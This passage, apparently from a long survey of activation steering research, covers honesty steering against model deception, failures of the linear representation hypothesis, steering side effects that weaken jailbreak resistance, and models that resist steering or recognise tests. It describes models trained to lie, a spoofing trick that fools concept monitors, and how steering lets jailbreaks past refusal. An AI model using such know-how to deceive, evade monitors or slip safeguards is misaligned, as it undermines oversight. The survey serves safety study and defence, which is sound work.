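| Told to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

Directions derived from instructed lying reduced uninstructed deception about as well as directions derived from uninstructed deception itself. A direction that represented only obedience should not have had this effect. Fabrication was rare without an instruction, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where it had occurred. The instructed direction made 97% of these answers honest, the uninstructed direction 86%, and random directions 35%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios, and the result for random directions shows that almost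 any disturbance stops some fabrication.

The reason the directions transfer is less clear. When Luikham computed the instructed and uninstructed directions from the answer tokens, their cosine similarity was about 0.5, so they partly overlapped. But the directions that steered best came from the last prompt token, where the similarity was only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may be more alike. If they aren't, two nearly unrelated directions can both make the same model more honest.

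### When prompting or fine-tuning works better

Simpler methods have often beaten steering. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, prompting controlled models better than steering did. Later that year, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of making 32 deliberately dishonest models more honest. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that the best single method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception, which raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than fine-tuning and prompting.

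Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier steering failed mostly because of poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. They note that steering reduced dishonesty by about 15% in the Anthropic study, whereas their own steering reduced it by 60% on MASK, from 46.4% to 18.8%. But the two studies used different models and tests, so part of the difference may be due to an easier task.

Results on AuditBench give the reply more support, because the old and new steering tools were tested on the same models and the new one found more than twice as many hidden behaviors. This shows that earlier results underestimated steering, but not that steering beats prompting or fine-tuning, because Herbster and colleagues compared their methods on MASK only with each other and with no steering.

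Direct comparisons give mixed results. On Llama 2 models, Ren and colleagues compared a system prompt asking for honesty with LoRRA, which fine-tunes the model to produce activations shifted along an honesty direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised honesty by 12.2 percentage points and LoRRA raised it by 6.6. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised it by 8.8 points and LoRRA by 13.1. Góral and colleagues found that depth-weighted steering beat LoRRA on both models they compared, by 38.0% to 28.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and by 33.9% to 29.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

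The prompt in Glover's experiment did badly partly because it conflicted with an explicit order to conceal. Steering acts directly on the activations, so it doesn't conflict with the order in the same way. Without such an order, a prompt is easier to try than steering.

### An honest answer that is still false

Suppose a travel company that sells tours of Melbourne uses the earlier model, which represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and instructs it to tell customers that the capital is Melbourne. Without steering, the model answers "Melbourne". The target method raises its projection on the honesty direction from −1 to 4, and it answers "Sydney". The steering has worked because the answer now matches the model's belief, and MASK would score it as honest even though it is false.

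If the company had instead told the model to say "Canberra", successful steering would have replaced a true answer with a false one.

Over many questions, better honesty usually means more true answers, because most of a capable model's beliefs are correct. Suppose a model has correct beliefs on 70 of 100 questions and false ones on the other 30. It never evades, and steering raises its honesty from 50% to 80% on both groups:

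| Answer under pressure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and true | 35 | 56 |
| Honest but false | 15 | 24 |
| Lie | 50 | 20 |

Steering adds 21 answers that are honest and true, but also 9 that are honest and false. A perfectly honest model would still give 30 false answers, and correcting those would take new information.

Honesty steering has the same limit in models trained to say false things. It can't recover a true answer that the model doesn't believe. Cooney points out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney examined seven families of models trained to lie and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

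## One vector that produces four behaviours

Hewitt showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a single vector can steer a language model toward four different tasks depending only on its length, and that adding two vectors that each steer toward one task can produce an unrelated third behavior. A control on activations, such as an honesty direction, may therefore work as intended at one strength but do something else at another strength or when combined with other directions.

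### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Hewitt looked for one direction v and four strengths α₁ to α₄ such that adding α₁v to the activations would make the model do only the first task, adding α₂v only the second, and so on. One task is to write text that another language model judges to be negative, for example when a user asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

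Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, using what the note calls a KL-regularized likelihood. An objective of this kind has the general form

loss = −ln P(example response) + λ × KL

The first term falls as the steered model gives higher probability to responses that show the wanted behavior, and the second is a distance penalty.

The search found one direction that steered selectively for four tasks at four lengths. In the second experiment, Hewitt found vectors v₁ and v₂ that each steered well for one task. Their sum steered the model toward a third task unrelated to either.

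The architecture doesn't rule this out. Many neurons stay almost silent until their input passes some level, and a few of them can make a behavior switch on and then off again. Let x be the strength of the push, and suppose that three neurons feed one behavior:

behavior = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

This is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and is 0 again when x is 3 or more. Three more sets of neurons could make other behaviours peak at 4, 6 and 8.

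A similar example covers the second experiment. Suppose v₁ is (1, 0), v₂ is (0, 1), the activation starts at (0, 0), and later layers compute three behaviors from its coordinates x and y:

A = max(0, x − y), B = max(0, y − x), C = x − max(0, x − y)

| Push | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum produces only C, without A or B. These are toy networks, but Hewitt got the corresponding results from common language models that nobody had designed to work this way.

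Olah's definition of the linear representation hypothesis requires a more intense feature to be a longer vector. For example, a hint that today is Monday should add a shorter Monday vector than a plain statement does. The first experiment contradicts this requirement, and the second contradicts the requirement that features combine by addition.

### What a limit on a projection controls

Caps and gates rely on the projection to measure how much of a trait is present. If one direction can produce several behaviours, limiting the projection may not control the behaviour. In the toy network with peaks at 2, 4, 6 and 8, an upper limit of 4 on the projection blocks the behaviours at 6 and 8 and allows the other two. It also moves an activation at 8 down to 4, which replaces one behaviour with another.

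Soft gates could have the same problem. DSAS, for example, applies half of the push when its probe returns a probability of 0.5. If the full push has a length of 8, half of it produces the behaviour seen at length 4, not a weaker version of the behaviour seen at length 8.

Hewitt varied the length of the added vector but did not test caps, which limit the activation's whole projection. Lu and colleagues measured what their cap on the Assistant Axis does at the limits they tried, and those measurements still hold. But we can no longer infer from them that the cap would behave similarly at an untested limit or in combination with a second control.

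Adding a direction can even suppress the concept it detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that separate examples of a concept from other examples very well, but suppress the concept when someone pushes along them and promote it when someone pushes the opposite way. Suppose a developer caps the projection along such a direction for toxicity. The cap would look sensible because toxic text has high projections, but enforcing it lowers the projection, which makes toxic text more likely. Someone could also raise the projection so that a monitor registers more of the concept while the text shows less of it, which the paper calls spoofing.

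### Are these vectors natural?

Gradient descent adjusts thousands of coordinates in whatever way lowers the loss, so it may find vectors that depend on quirks of the network. A defender of the hypothesis can argue that such vectors are unnatural and don't correspond to features, unlike a difference of means or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that vectors from gradient descent steer better and damage the text less, and that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object. Hewitt thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

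The reply has some merit, because two successful searches show that badly behaved directions exist but don't show that they are common. But networks also learn non-linear representations without anyone searching for them. Hewitt cites a 2024 study in which Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that they stored positions in nested layers, like an onion. This example counters the objection that such representations are unnatural, though the networks weren't much like today's language models.

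Vectors made by the ordinary recipes also depart from the linear picture, though usually less. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried several ways of applying two vectors at once. All of them reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and often one trait dominated. Unequal lengths may be part of the cause. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for different traits differ greatly in length, and that the longest one changes from layer to layer. If one vector is (10, 0) and the other is (0, 2), their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first and only 0.20 with the second. Scaling the vectors to equal length gives them equal weight in the sum. In the experiments on pairs of vectors, this made the text more coherent, but one trait seemed to dominate even more, so unequal lengths can't be the whole explanation.

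In a more serious case, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built a fixed vector to favor correct answers and applied it to Gemma 3 4B on two question sets, BBQ (about social bias) and SafetyBench. The vector favored whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. In the earlier TruthfulQA example, a hypothetical push lifted a true answer from 40% past a myth at 50%, whereas this vector would have widened the myth's lead.

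The vector's direction also depended on which answers the model already preferred in the questions used to build it. Vectors built from questions where the model preferred the correct answer pointed almost the opposite way from those built from questions where it preferred the wrong one, even though the experimenters subtracted "wrong" from "correct" in both cases. The vector was therefore closer to a direction for the model's preferred answer than to one for correctness. It would still pass a test for correctness that used questions the model mostly gets right.

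In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. Shukla broke each vector down into entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and checked whether the entry for the right concept was among the top 20. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, it was there at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The dictionary may partly explain this result, since an autoencoder can split a concept among several entries or describe an entry badly. But a vector can change the output in the expected way without matching what another method identifies as the concept.

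Different vectors can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of vectors at one layer produce indistinguishable behavior. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) produce identical text, though the two vectors point in different directions. This may be why Luikham could make a model more honest with two directions that were nearly at right angles. Together with Hewitt's result, this means that vectors and behaviors don't correspond one to one.

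### What remains linear

There is still a good deal of evidence for directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the hypothesis. It attributes some failures to superposition, because a direction estimated from limited examples can pick up other features that co-occur with the target. In that case the concept does have a direction, but the experimenter has measured it badly.

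Single neurons also seem to have fairly stable meanings. Shone and Dunlap tested this by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Hewitt calls the amount of linear structure in networks interesting and surprising, and accepts that a model may use a direction linearly "sometimes and in some contexts". But Hewitt objects to relying on that linearity when designing controls.

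Some linearity over short distances would appear even if concepts had no directions at all. For a small push, the change in any smooth function f is approximately

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α × (slope of f at h in the direction v)

Doubling a small α approximately doubles the effect. This approximation gets worse as α grows, and the slope depends on the starting activation h. Suppose a trait's strength at activation (x, y) is x times y, so adding α(1, 0) changes it linearly in α. With α = 1, this raises the trait from 2 to 4 when the starting activation is (1, 2), but lowers it from −2 to −4 when the starting activation is (1, −2).

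This is one way to understand why the same vector for the same concept can work on one example and fail on another, which Gao (2026) calls the puzzle of steering in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*. Gao proposes an alternative in which each concept has a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it, divided into sectors that are sensitive or insensitive to steering. If this is right, the projection on the axis leaves out part of what determines whether steering works.

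### Predicting when steering will fail

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors are "not a panacea". Their effects varied greatly between behaviors, and steering hardly worked for some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, looked for signs of this unreliability in the activations used to build a vector. Braun tested Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality.

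One useful sign is how well the contrasting pairs agree. For each pair, Braun took the difference between the two activations and measured its cosine similarity with the final steering vector. Higher similarity predicted more reliable steering. Two sets of pairs show why the average alone hides this:

| Differences in the two pairs | Steering vector | Cosine similarity with it |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.97 |
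| (4, 8) and (4, −8) | (4, 0) | 0.45 |

Both sets give the same vector. In the second set, each pair differs mostly in the other coordinate, so the average describes neither pair well.

The other sign is how far apart the two kinds of activations lie along the steering direction, compared with their spread. A standard measure is

d′ = (mean with the trait − mean without it) / standard deviation

If the means are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff halfway between the means sorts about 98% of examples correctly. If the standard deviation is 8, d′ is 0.5 and the cutoff sorts only 60% correctly. Braun found that steering worked more reliably for behaviors with better separation.

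Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behavior pointed in different directions, yet they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behavior is hard to steer. According to Braun, such behaviors are hard to steer because the model represents them non-linearly, so no single direction approximates them well.

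Both signs are easy to check, because they need only the activations the experimenter has already collected. However, the evidence for them comes from one older model and from multiple-choice questions. Good separation alone also doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer the model the right way, since the inverted directions described above separate their concepts very well but still steer it the wrong way.

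### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. So when a steered model admits to something that it otherwise denies, the admission may not reveal what the model really believes.

A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target. The function from prompts to the activations they produce is not surjective for prompts up to a given length, because there are finitely many such prompts and the activation space is continuous. Steering moves an activation off one of the points that prompts reach, so another prompt could produce the steered state only if steering moved the activation exactly onto another of those points.

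To prove that this almost never happens, Mishra and colleagues take two prompts, s and s′, and define

g = ‖steered activation for s − ordinary activation for s′‖²

which is zero only if the two match exactly. If the neurons use smooth functions, g is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set with no volume. With a single weight w, for instance, (w² − 2)² is zero only at √2 and −√2, and a weight drawn at random from a bell curve has a probability of zero of being either number.

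It is then enough to show that g is not zero everywhere. For a random steering vector, g with a push of zero is the distance between the activations of two different prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown to be almost surely nonzero. A difference of means is harder because it depends on the same weights as the activations, so Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the activations don't match. They also consider a vector chosen to make the activations match at one token, and show that the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

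The proof assumes that the weights were drawn from an ordinary random distribution and then trained for a finite number of steps. It also assumes smooth neurons and exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. Mishra and colleagues got the same experimental results with a model whose numbers were rounded to four bits, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The proof's main limitation is that it covers only exact matches. Even a push one billionth of a unit long leads to a state that no prompt produces, though the model would almost certainly write the same text as without the push. The proof does not show whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the steered one to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work.

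Their experiments suggest that ordinary steering moves activations a substantial distance. They steered three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, away from refusal or toward an "evil" persona. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steering it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

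They also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With 32 or more, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but each increase in the number of examples moved its activations further from the steered ones. Similar behavior therefore came from different internal states, so a prompt may lead to the same answer as steering even if, as the theorem concludes, it can't lead to the same state. Conversely, a model that complies under steering may still resist attacks that use only text. One version of Llama 3 8B, trained to resist such attacks, complied with none of 572 harmful requests when forced to begin its answer with "Here", but with 91% of them under steering.

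The proof also weakens one possible definition of a natural vector, which is that a prompt could produce the state that results from steering with it. By that definition, neither difference-of-means vectors nor Hewitt's vectors are natural.

So a steered confession may be true, but it doesn't show that the model held the confessed belief beforehand. Steering shows that changing the activations changes the answer, but that answer comes from a state the model would not have entered in ordinary use. Glover's steered model, for example, disclosed a real defect in a battery and then exaggerated it.

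### What a model reports and what it does

A model's statements about itself are a special case, because their truth depends on its own behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested whether steering changes self-reports and behavior together. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and, in a separate context, while it performed a task that involved taking risks. The study covered four open models, two tasks, two questionnaires and nine ways of extracting a vector.

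A vector's effect depended on its source. Vectors from personality descriptions, such as a risk-taker's, changed questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed choices more than random directions did in 0 of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices in the task changed its behavior in all 16 tests, but their effect on questionnaire answers stayed within the range for random directions.

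Only vectors from instructions about the task itself moved both, and only weakly. Much of that effect came from wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions associated with surface cues, mostly words about quantities, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behavior, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

The researchers then combined a vector that moved the choices with one that moved the questionnaire answers. The choices and answers changed in the same direction in 91% of cases. This is evidence for the linear picture, since each vector mostly kept its effect when combined with the other, unlike the pair in Hewitt's second experiment. Reversing the sign of the questionnaire vector made the model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one in 77.4% of cases, up from 8.5%.

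Suppose a model chooses safe options and describes itself as cautious. Someone then adds a vector taken from descriptions of risk-takers. The model now describes itself as a risk-taker but still chooses safe options, so its self-description is false. A second vector could make its choices risky too, and its self-description would be true again. An auditor who compared the model's self-descriptions with its choices would find that they matched, even though a separate vector had produced each.

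## What steering one trait does to others

Steering one trait often changes others as well, and the damage can go unnoticed until someone tests for it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests. The steered models kept most of their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became much easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. With one common method, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B on manipulative prompts fell from 55 to 27 out of 100.

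### Three kinds of specificity

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but they often refuse harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé call steering specific if it changes only the trait it targets, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tests, here MMLU and the school mathematics of GSM8K.
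- Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behavior that ought to stay the same, here refusing plainly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behavior under changed conditions, here when someone puts a harmful request inside a jailbreak.

They reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most included a test of the first kind, two included at least a partial test of the second, and none included a test of the third.

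They tested five methods. Four add a vector at one layer and one token position: the difference of means, the weights of a probe, a vector trained by gradient descent to make the wanted answers more likely, and a combination of the last two. The fifth builds one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts some of the overlap from the first, and removes the resulting direction from the activations.

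Safety was a goal from the start, so the training examples for the first four methods included refusals of harmful requests to preserve that behavior. Goyal and Daumé looked for the steering strength that gave the largest gap between how often a model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous and how often it answered harmful ones. Their jailbreak test combined each of 25 prompts that people had circulated online with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 attacks.

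The table shows the results for the difference of means, without and with steering. The safety score is 100 minus the harmfulness score from an automatic classifier.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, jailbreaks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 55% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 62% → 59% |
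| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | 49% → 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 29% → 29% |

All five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models, by 19 to 30 points in the larger Llama and by 5 to 18 points in the others. The smallest loss, 5 points in Qwen, came from the gradient-descent vector, which also cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Goyal and Daumé count only that MMLU drop as a statistically significant loss of general ability, although the larger Llama's seven-point drop on MMLU is not negligible.

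Including refusals in the training examples made little difference. When steered with the difference of means, the larger Llama lost 28 points under jailbreaks whether or not the examples included refusals.

### Why the attacks got through

Goyal and Daumé compared the activations for different kinds of request and found that adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moves its activations toward those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer jailbroken ones.

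Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection on a refusal direction is above 5, and steering lowers every projection by 3:

| Request | Projection before | Projection after | Refused before? | Refused after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 12 | 9 | yes | yes |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 7 | 4 | yes | no |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 6 | 3 | yes | no |
| Ordinary | 1 | −2 | no | no |

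Plainly harmful requests start so far above the threshold that testing on them would not reveal the problem. In this example, a push of 1.5 would let the harmless request through and still block the jailbreak. But real harmless requests and jailbreaks overlap, so no single strength separates them. Tuning the strength on known jailbreaks could help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new ones.

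### Traits that seem unrelated to refusal

Refusal is closely tied to a model's safety training, but in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026; not the team behind ITI) found that vectors for traits with no obvious connection to that training had effects similar to those of steering against refusal. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to build vectors for traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

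Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple jailbreaks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Steering toward flattery or openness generally made attacks more successful, while steering toward coordinating with other AIs made them less successful. A trait's side effects therefore can't be reliably predicted from its name.

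The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction, which is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, is a better guide. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of c, a push of length L along one changes the projection on the other by L × c. At a cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 along the steering vector raises the projection on the refusal direction by 3. At −0.3, the same push lowers it by 3, which means less refusal. Overlaps this large are very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. At that cosine, a push of 10 would change the projection by only 0.16.

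In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this cosine accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation in how strongly different vectors affected one type of jailbreak. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it accounted for almost none. The relationship was steepest in the largest models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a cosine 0.1 lower was associated with a success rate about 18 points higher per unit of steering strength. The reported statistics suggest that only about nine vectors were tested per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern held in three model families.

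### Removing the overlap

If overlap causes the side effect, an obvious remedy is to subtract it from the steering vector before use. Let the steering direction v be (1, 0) and the refusal direction r be (0.3, 0.954), so that their cosine is 0.3. The cleaned vector is

v − (v·r) r = (1, 0) − 0.3 × (0.3, 0.954) = (0.91, −0.286)

Adding 10 times this vector leaves the projection on r unchanged and moves the activation 9.1 along v, which is 91% of the intended effect. The share kept is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between v and r, so it falls from 91% at a cosine of 0.3 to 19% at 0.9. Two closely related traits, such as needless and justified refusal, may therefore be hard to separate this way.

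When Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the overlap with the refusal direction r from their steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15 to 25% in the models above 3 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the finding that the cosine with r predicts most of the effect. One explanation they offer is that refusal depends on several directions. Suppose a second refusal direction s is at right angles to r and also has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector v. Subtracting the overlap with r leaves the overlap with s unchanged, so a push of 10 still moves the activation by 3 along s. If vectors that oppose one refusal direction tend to oppose the others, the cosine with r would predict the damage well even though r accounts for only part of it.

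The other likely reason is that later layers can still turn the cleaned push into a change in refusal.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by learning which direction to remove. Gradient descent looks for the direction whose removal from the steering vector best restores refusals of harmful prompts, subject to two limits. On prompts about the target trait, the KL divergence from the original steered model must stay small, and on harmless prompts the model must not become more likely to refuse. Because the search works from the model's outputs, it takes the later layers into account. (They named the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with the conditional steering method of that name.)

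The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of harmful prompt, most of them jailbreaks:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept between 88 and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. They also worked against three kinds of attack not used in training. Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on harmless prompts raised needless refusals by 13 points, and dropping both limits raised them by 50.

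Much of the damage to refusal can therefore be removed, at least for the three traits tested, which were chosen because they were easy to steer. But someone has to identify the side effect and supply prompts that reveal it. A vector cleaned to protect refusal could still make a model more flattering or less accurate.

### Side effects on truthfulness and other traits

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more widely. Their benchmark, which grew out of their SteeringControl benchmark of 2025, has 18 datasets. They steered three small models to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination or to remove refusal, using five methods, and then measured everything else. They summarize the side effects in one number:

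entanglement = √( average of (score with steering − score without)² )

If three other scores change by 0, 3 and −4 points, the entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9. Squaring makes gains and losses count equally, so a high value means steering changed the other scores a lot, for better or worse.

Every method had substantial side effects. Social behaviors, such as flattery and describing oneself as human, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusal often made the models worse at judging everyday moral questions, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Conditional steering often reduced the side effects with little loss of the intended effect.

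In the 2025 version, scores on TruthfulQA and reasoning tests changed relatively little under most methods. Siu and colleagues point out that earlier studies of removing refusal usually looked for side effects on these same tests, where the damage was smallest. In this version of TruthfulQA, the model chose between one true and one false statement, so the scores are weak evidence about truthfulness in long answers.

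Steering against hallucination can also make a model's answers less accurate. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, the Arkansas Razorbacks won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, but an altered document names the Duke Blue Devils, and the test counts "Duke" as the right answer. Steered with the difference of means, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the document's answer 80% of the time, up from 55%. Its accuracy without a document barely changed, from 42% to 40%, but it fell from 25% to 4% when the document covered a similar but irrelevant topic, such as the 1996 championship.

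The steering made the model rely more on whatever text it was given. Researchers call this a reduction in hallucination, and it makes answers more accurate when the documents are correct and relevant. When a document is false, the steering replaces a true answer with a false one.

Ding and colleagues asked whether steering still works when conditions change. FaithSteer-BENCH fixes the steering strength once, on separate data, and then applies three tests. Steering has to produce the target behavior reliably, leave scores on general tests nearly intact, and keep most of its effect under role-play prompts, changed templates and encoded text. For refusal, they report full results on all three tests for two methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and ITI, on four models. Steering raised the average rate of the target answer, but all eight combinations failed the first test, which also requires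 a minimum score and stable results. Contrastive Activation Addition preserved general abilities in all four models, while ITI did so in none. Only Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma 7B passed the third test.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat steered with ITI, encoding the hallucination questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, cut the average probability of the target answer from 0.83 to 0.48. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that steering is brittle. But 0.48 is close to chance for two options, so the model may have been unable to read the questions. Comparing it with the unsteered model on the same encoded text would settle this.

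### Models that notice or resist steering

Some models recover from steering while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them toward an unrelated concept at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering was still on.

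Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer like this in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% in four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

Self-correction seems to be triggered mostly by the off-topic text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often and more successfully than the steered model did. The earlier text can't be the whole explanation, because the text after a correction stayed on topic better than text that the steered model wrote after an on-topic opening of the same length. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

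Models trained to detect steering can become more susceptible to it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training seven models to report when they are being steered. The trained models detected up to 95.5% of attempts to steer them toward concepts that were not in their training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. But they were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering on a set of factual questions, and they complied with more harmful requests.

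These results matter for safety testing because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Researchers steer them away from this recognition to see their ordinary behavior. The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this could fail as models improve. A model would recover from a weak push, and no useful strength would be left if any push strong enough to prevent recovery also made the output incoherent.

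The author tested this by steering Gemma 3 models toward false facts, since steering against test awareness also means getting a model to accept something false. One question was what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, but the vector, taken from the words "owl" and "hawk", pushed the models toward "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left their coding ability mostly intact, while larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl". In the three smaller models, the range of useful steering strengths also shrank as model size increased for a question about planets and one about geography, where the vector pushed from "Canberra" toward "Sydney".

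This is weak evidence about test awareness. The experiment used three questions, five short coding problems and the simplest kind of steering. The author concedes that a specific, well-known fact may be unusually hard to override, and that a vague impression of being in a test could be easier to change. The author also suspects larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, which would explain the result without active resistance. One reader reported no clear decline when using a different steering method on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters.

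If redundancy is the explanation, it also makes errors harder to correct. A large model that had firmly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney would be just as hard to steer toward Canberra.

### Checks before relying on a control

No single test would have caught all of these failures. A developer who plans to depend on a steering control should at least check the following, at the exact strength and on the exact model that users will get:

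- The control beats a random push of the same length and a plain prompt, on data that played no part in building it.
- The behaviors closest to the target still work. For needless refusal, these include refusing harmful requests. For reliance on documents, they include ignoring irrelevant ones.
- Those behaviors also survive jailbreaks, role-play, misleading documents and other languages, including kinds of attack that nobody used for tuning. The sample has to be large, because even if none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be 3%.
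- Scores for knowledge, reasoning, coherence, flattery and bias hold up one by one, since an average can hide a large loss in one of them.
- The vector has little overlap with known directions for refusal and general ability. This takes seconds to compute and can rule a vector out, but a low cosine does not show that it is safe.
- Long answers stay steered to the end. Someone should repeat this check for every new version of the model, because resistance may grow with capability.
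- If the control is supposed to make answers more truthful, their accuracy rises against an outside source, both on questions the unsteered model gets right and on questions it gets wrong. Honesty scores, agreement with a document and fewer refusals can't stand in for this.

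## What can be proved about such controls

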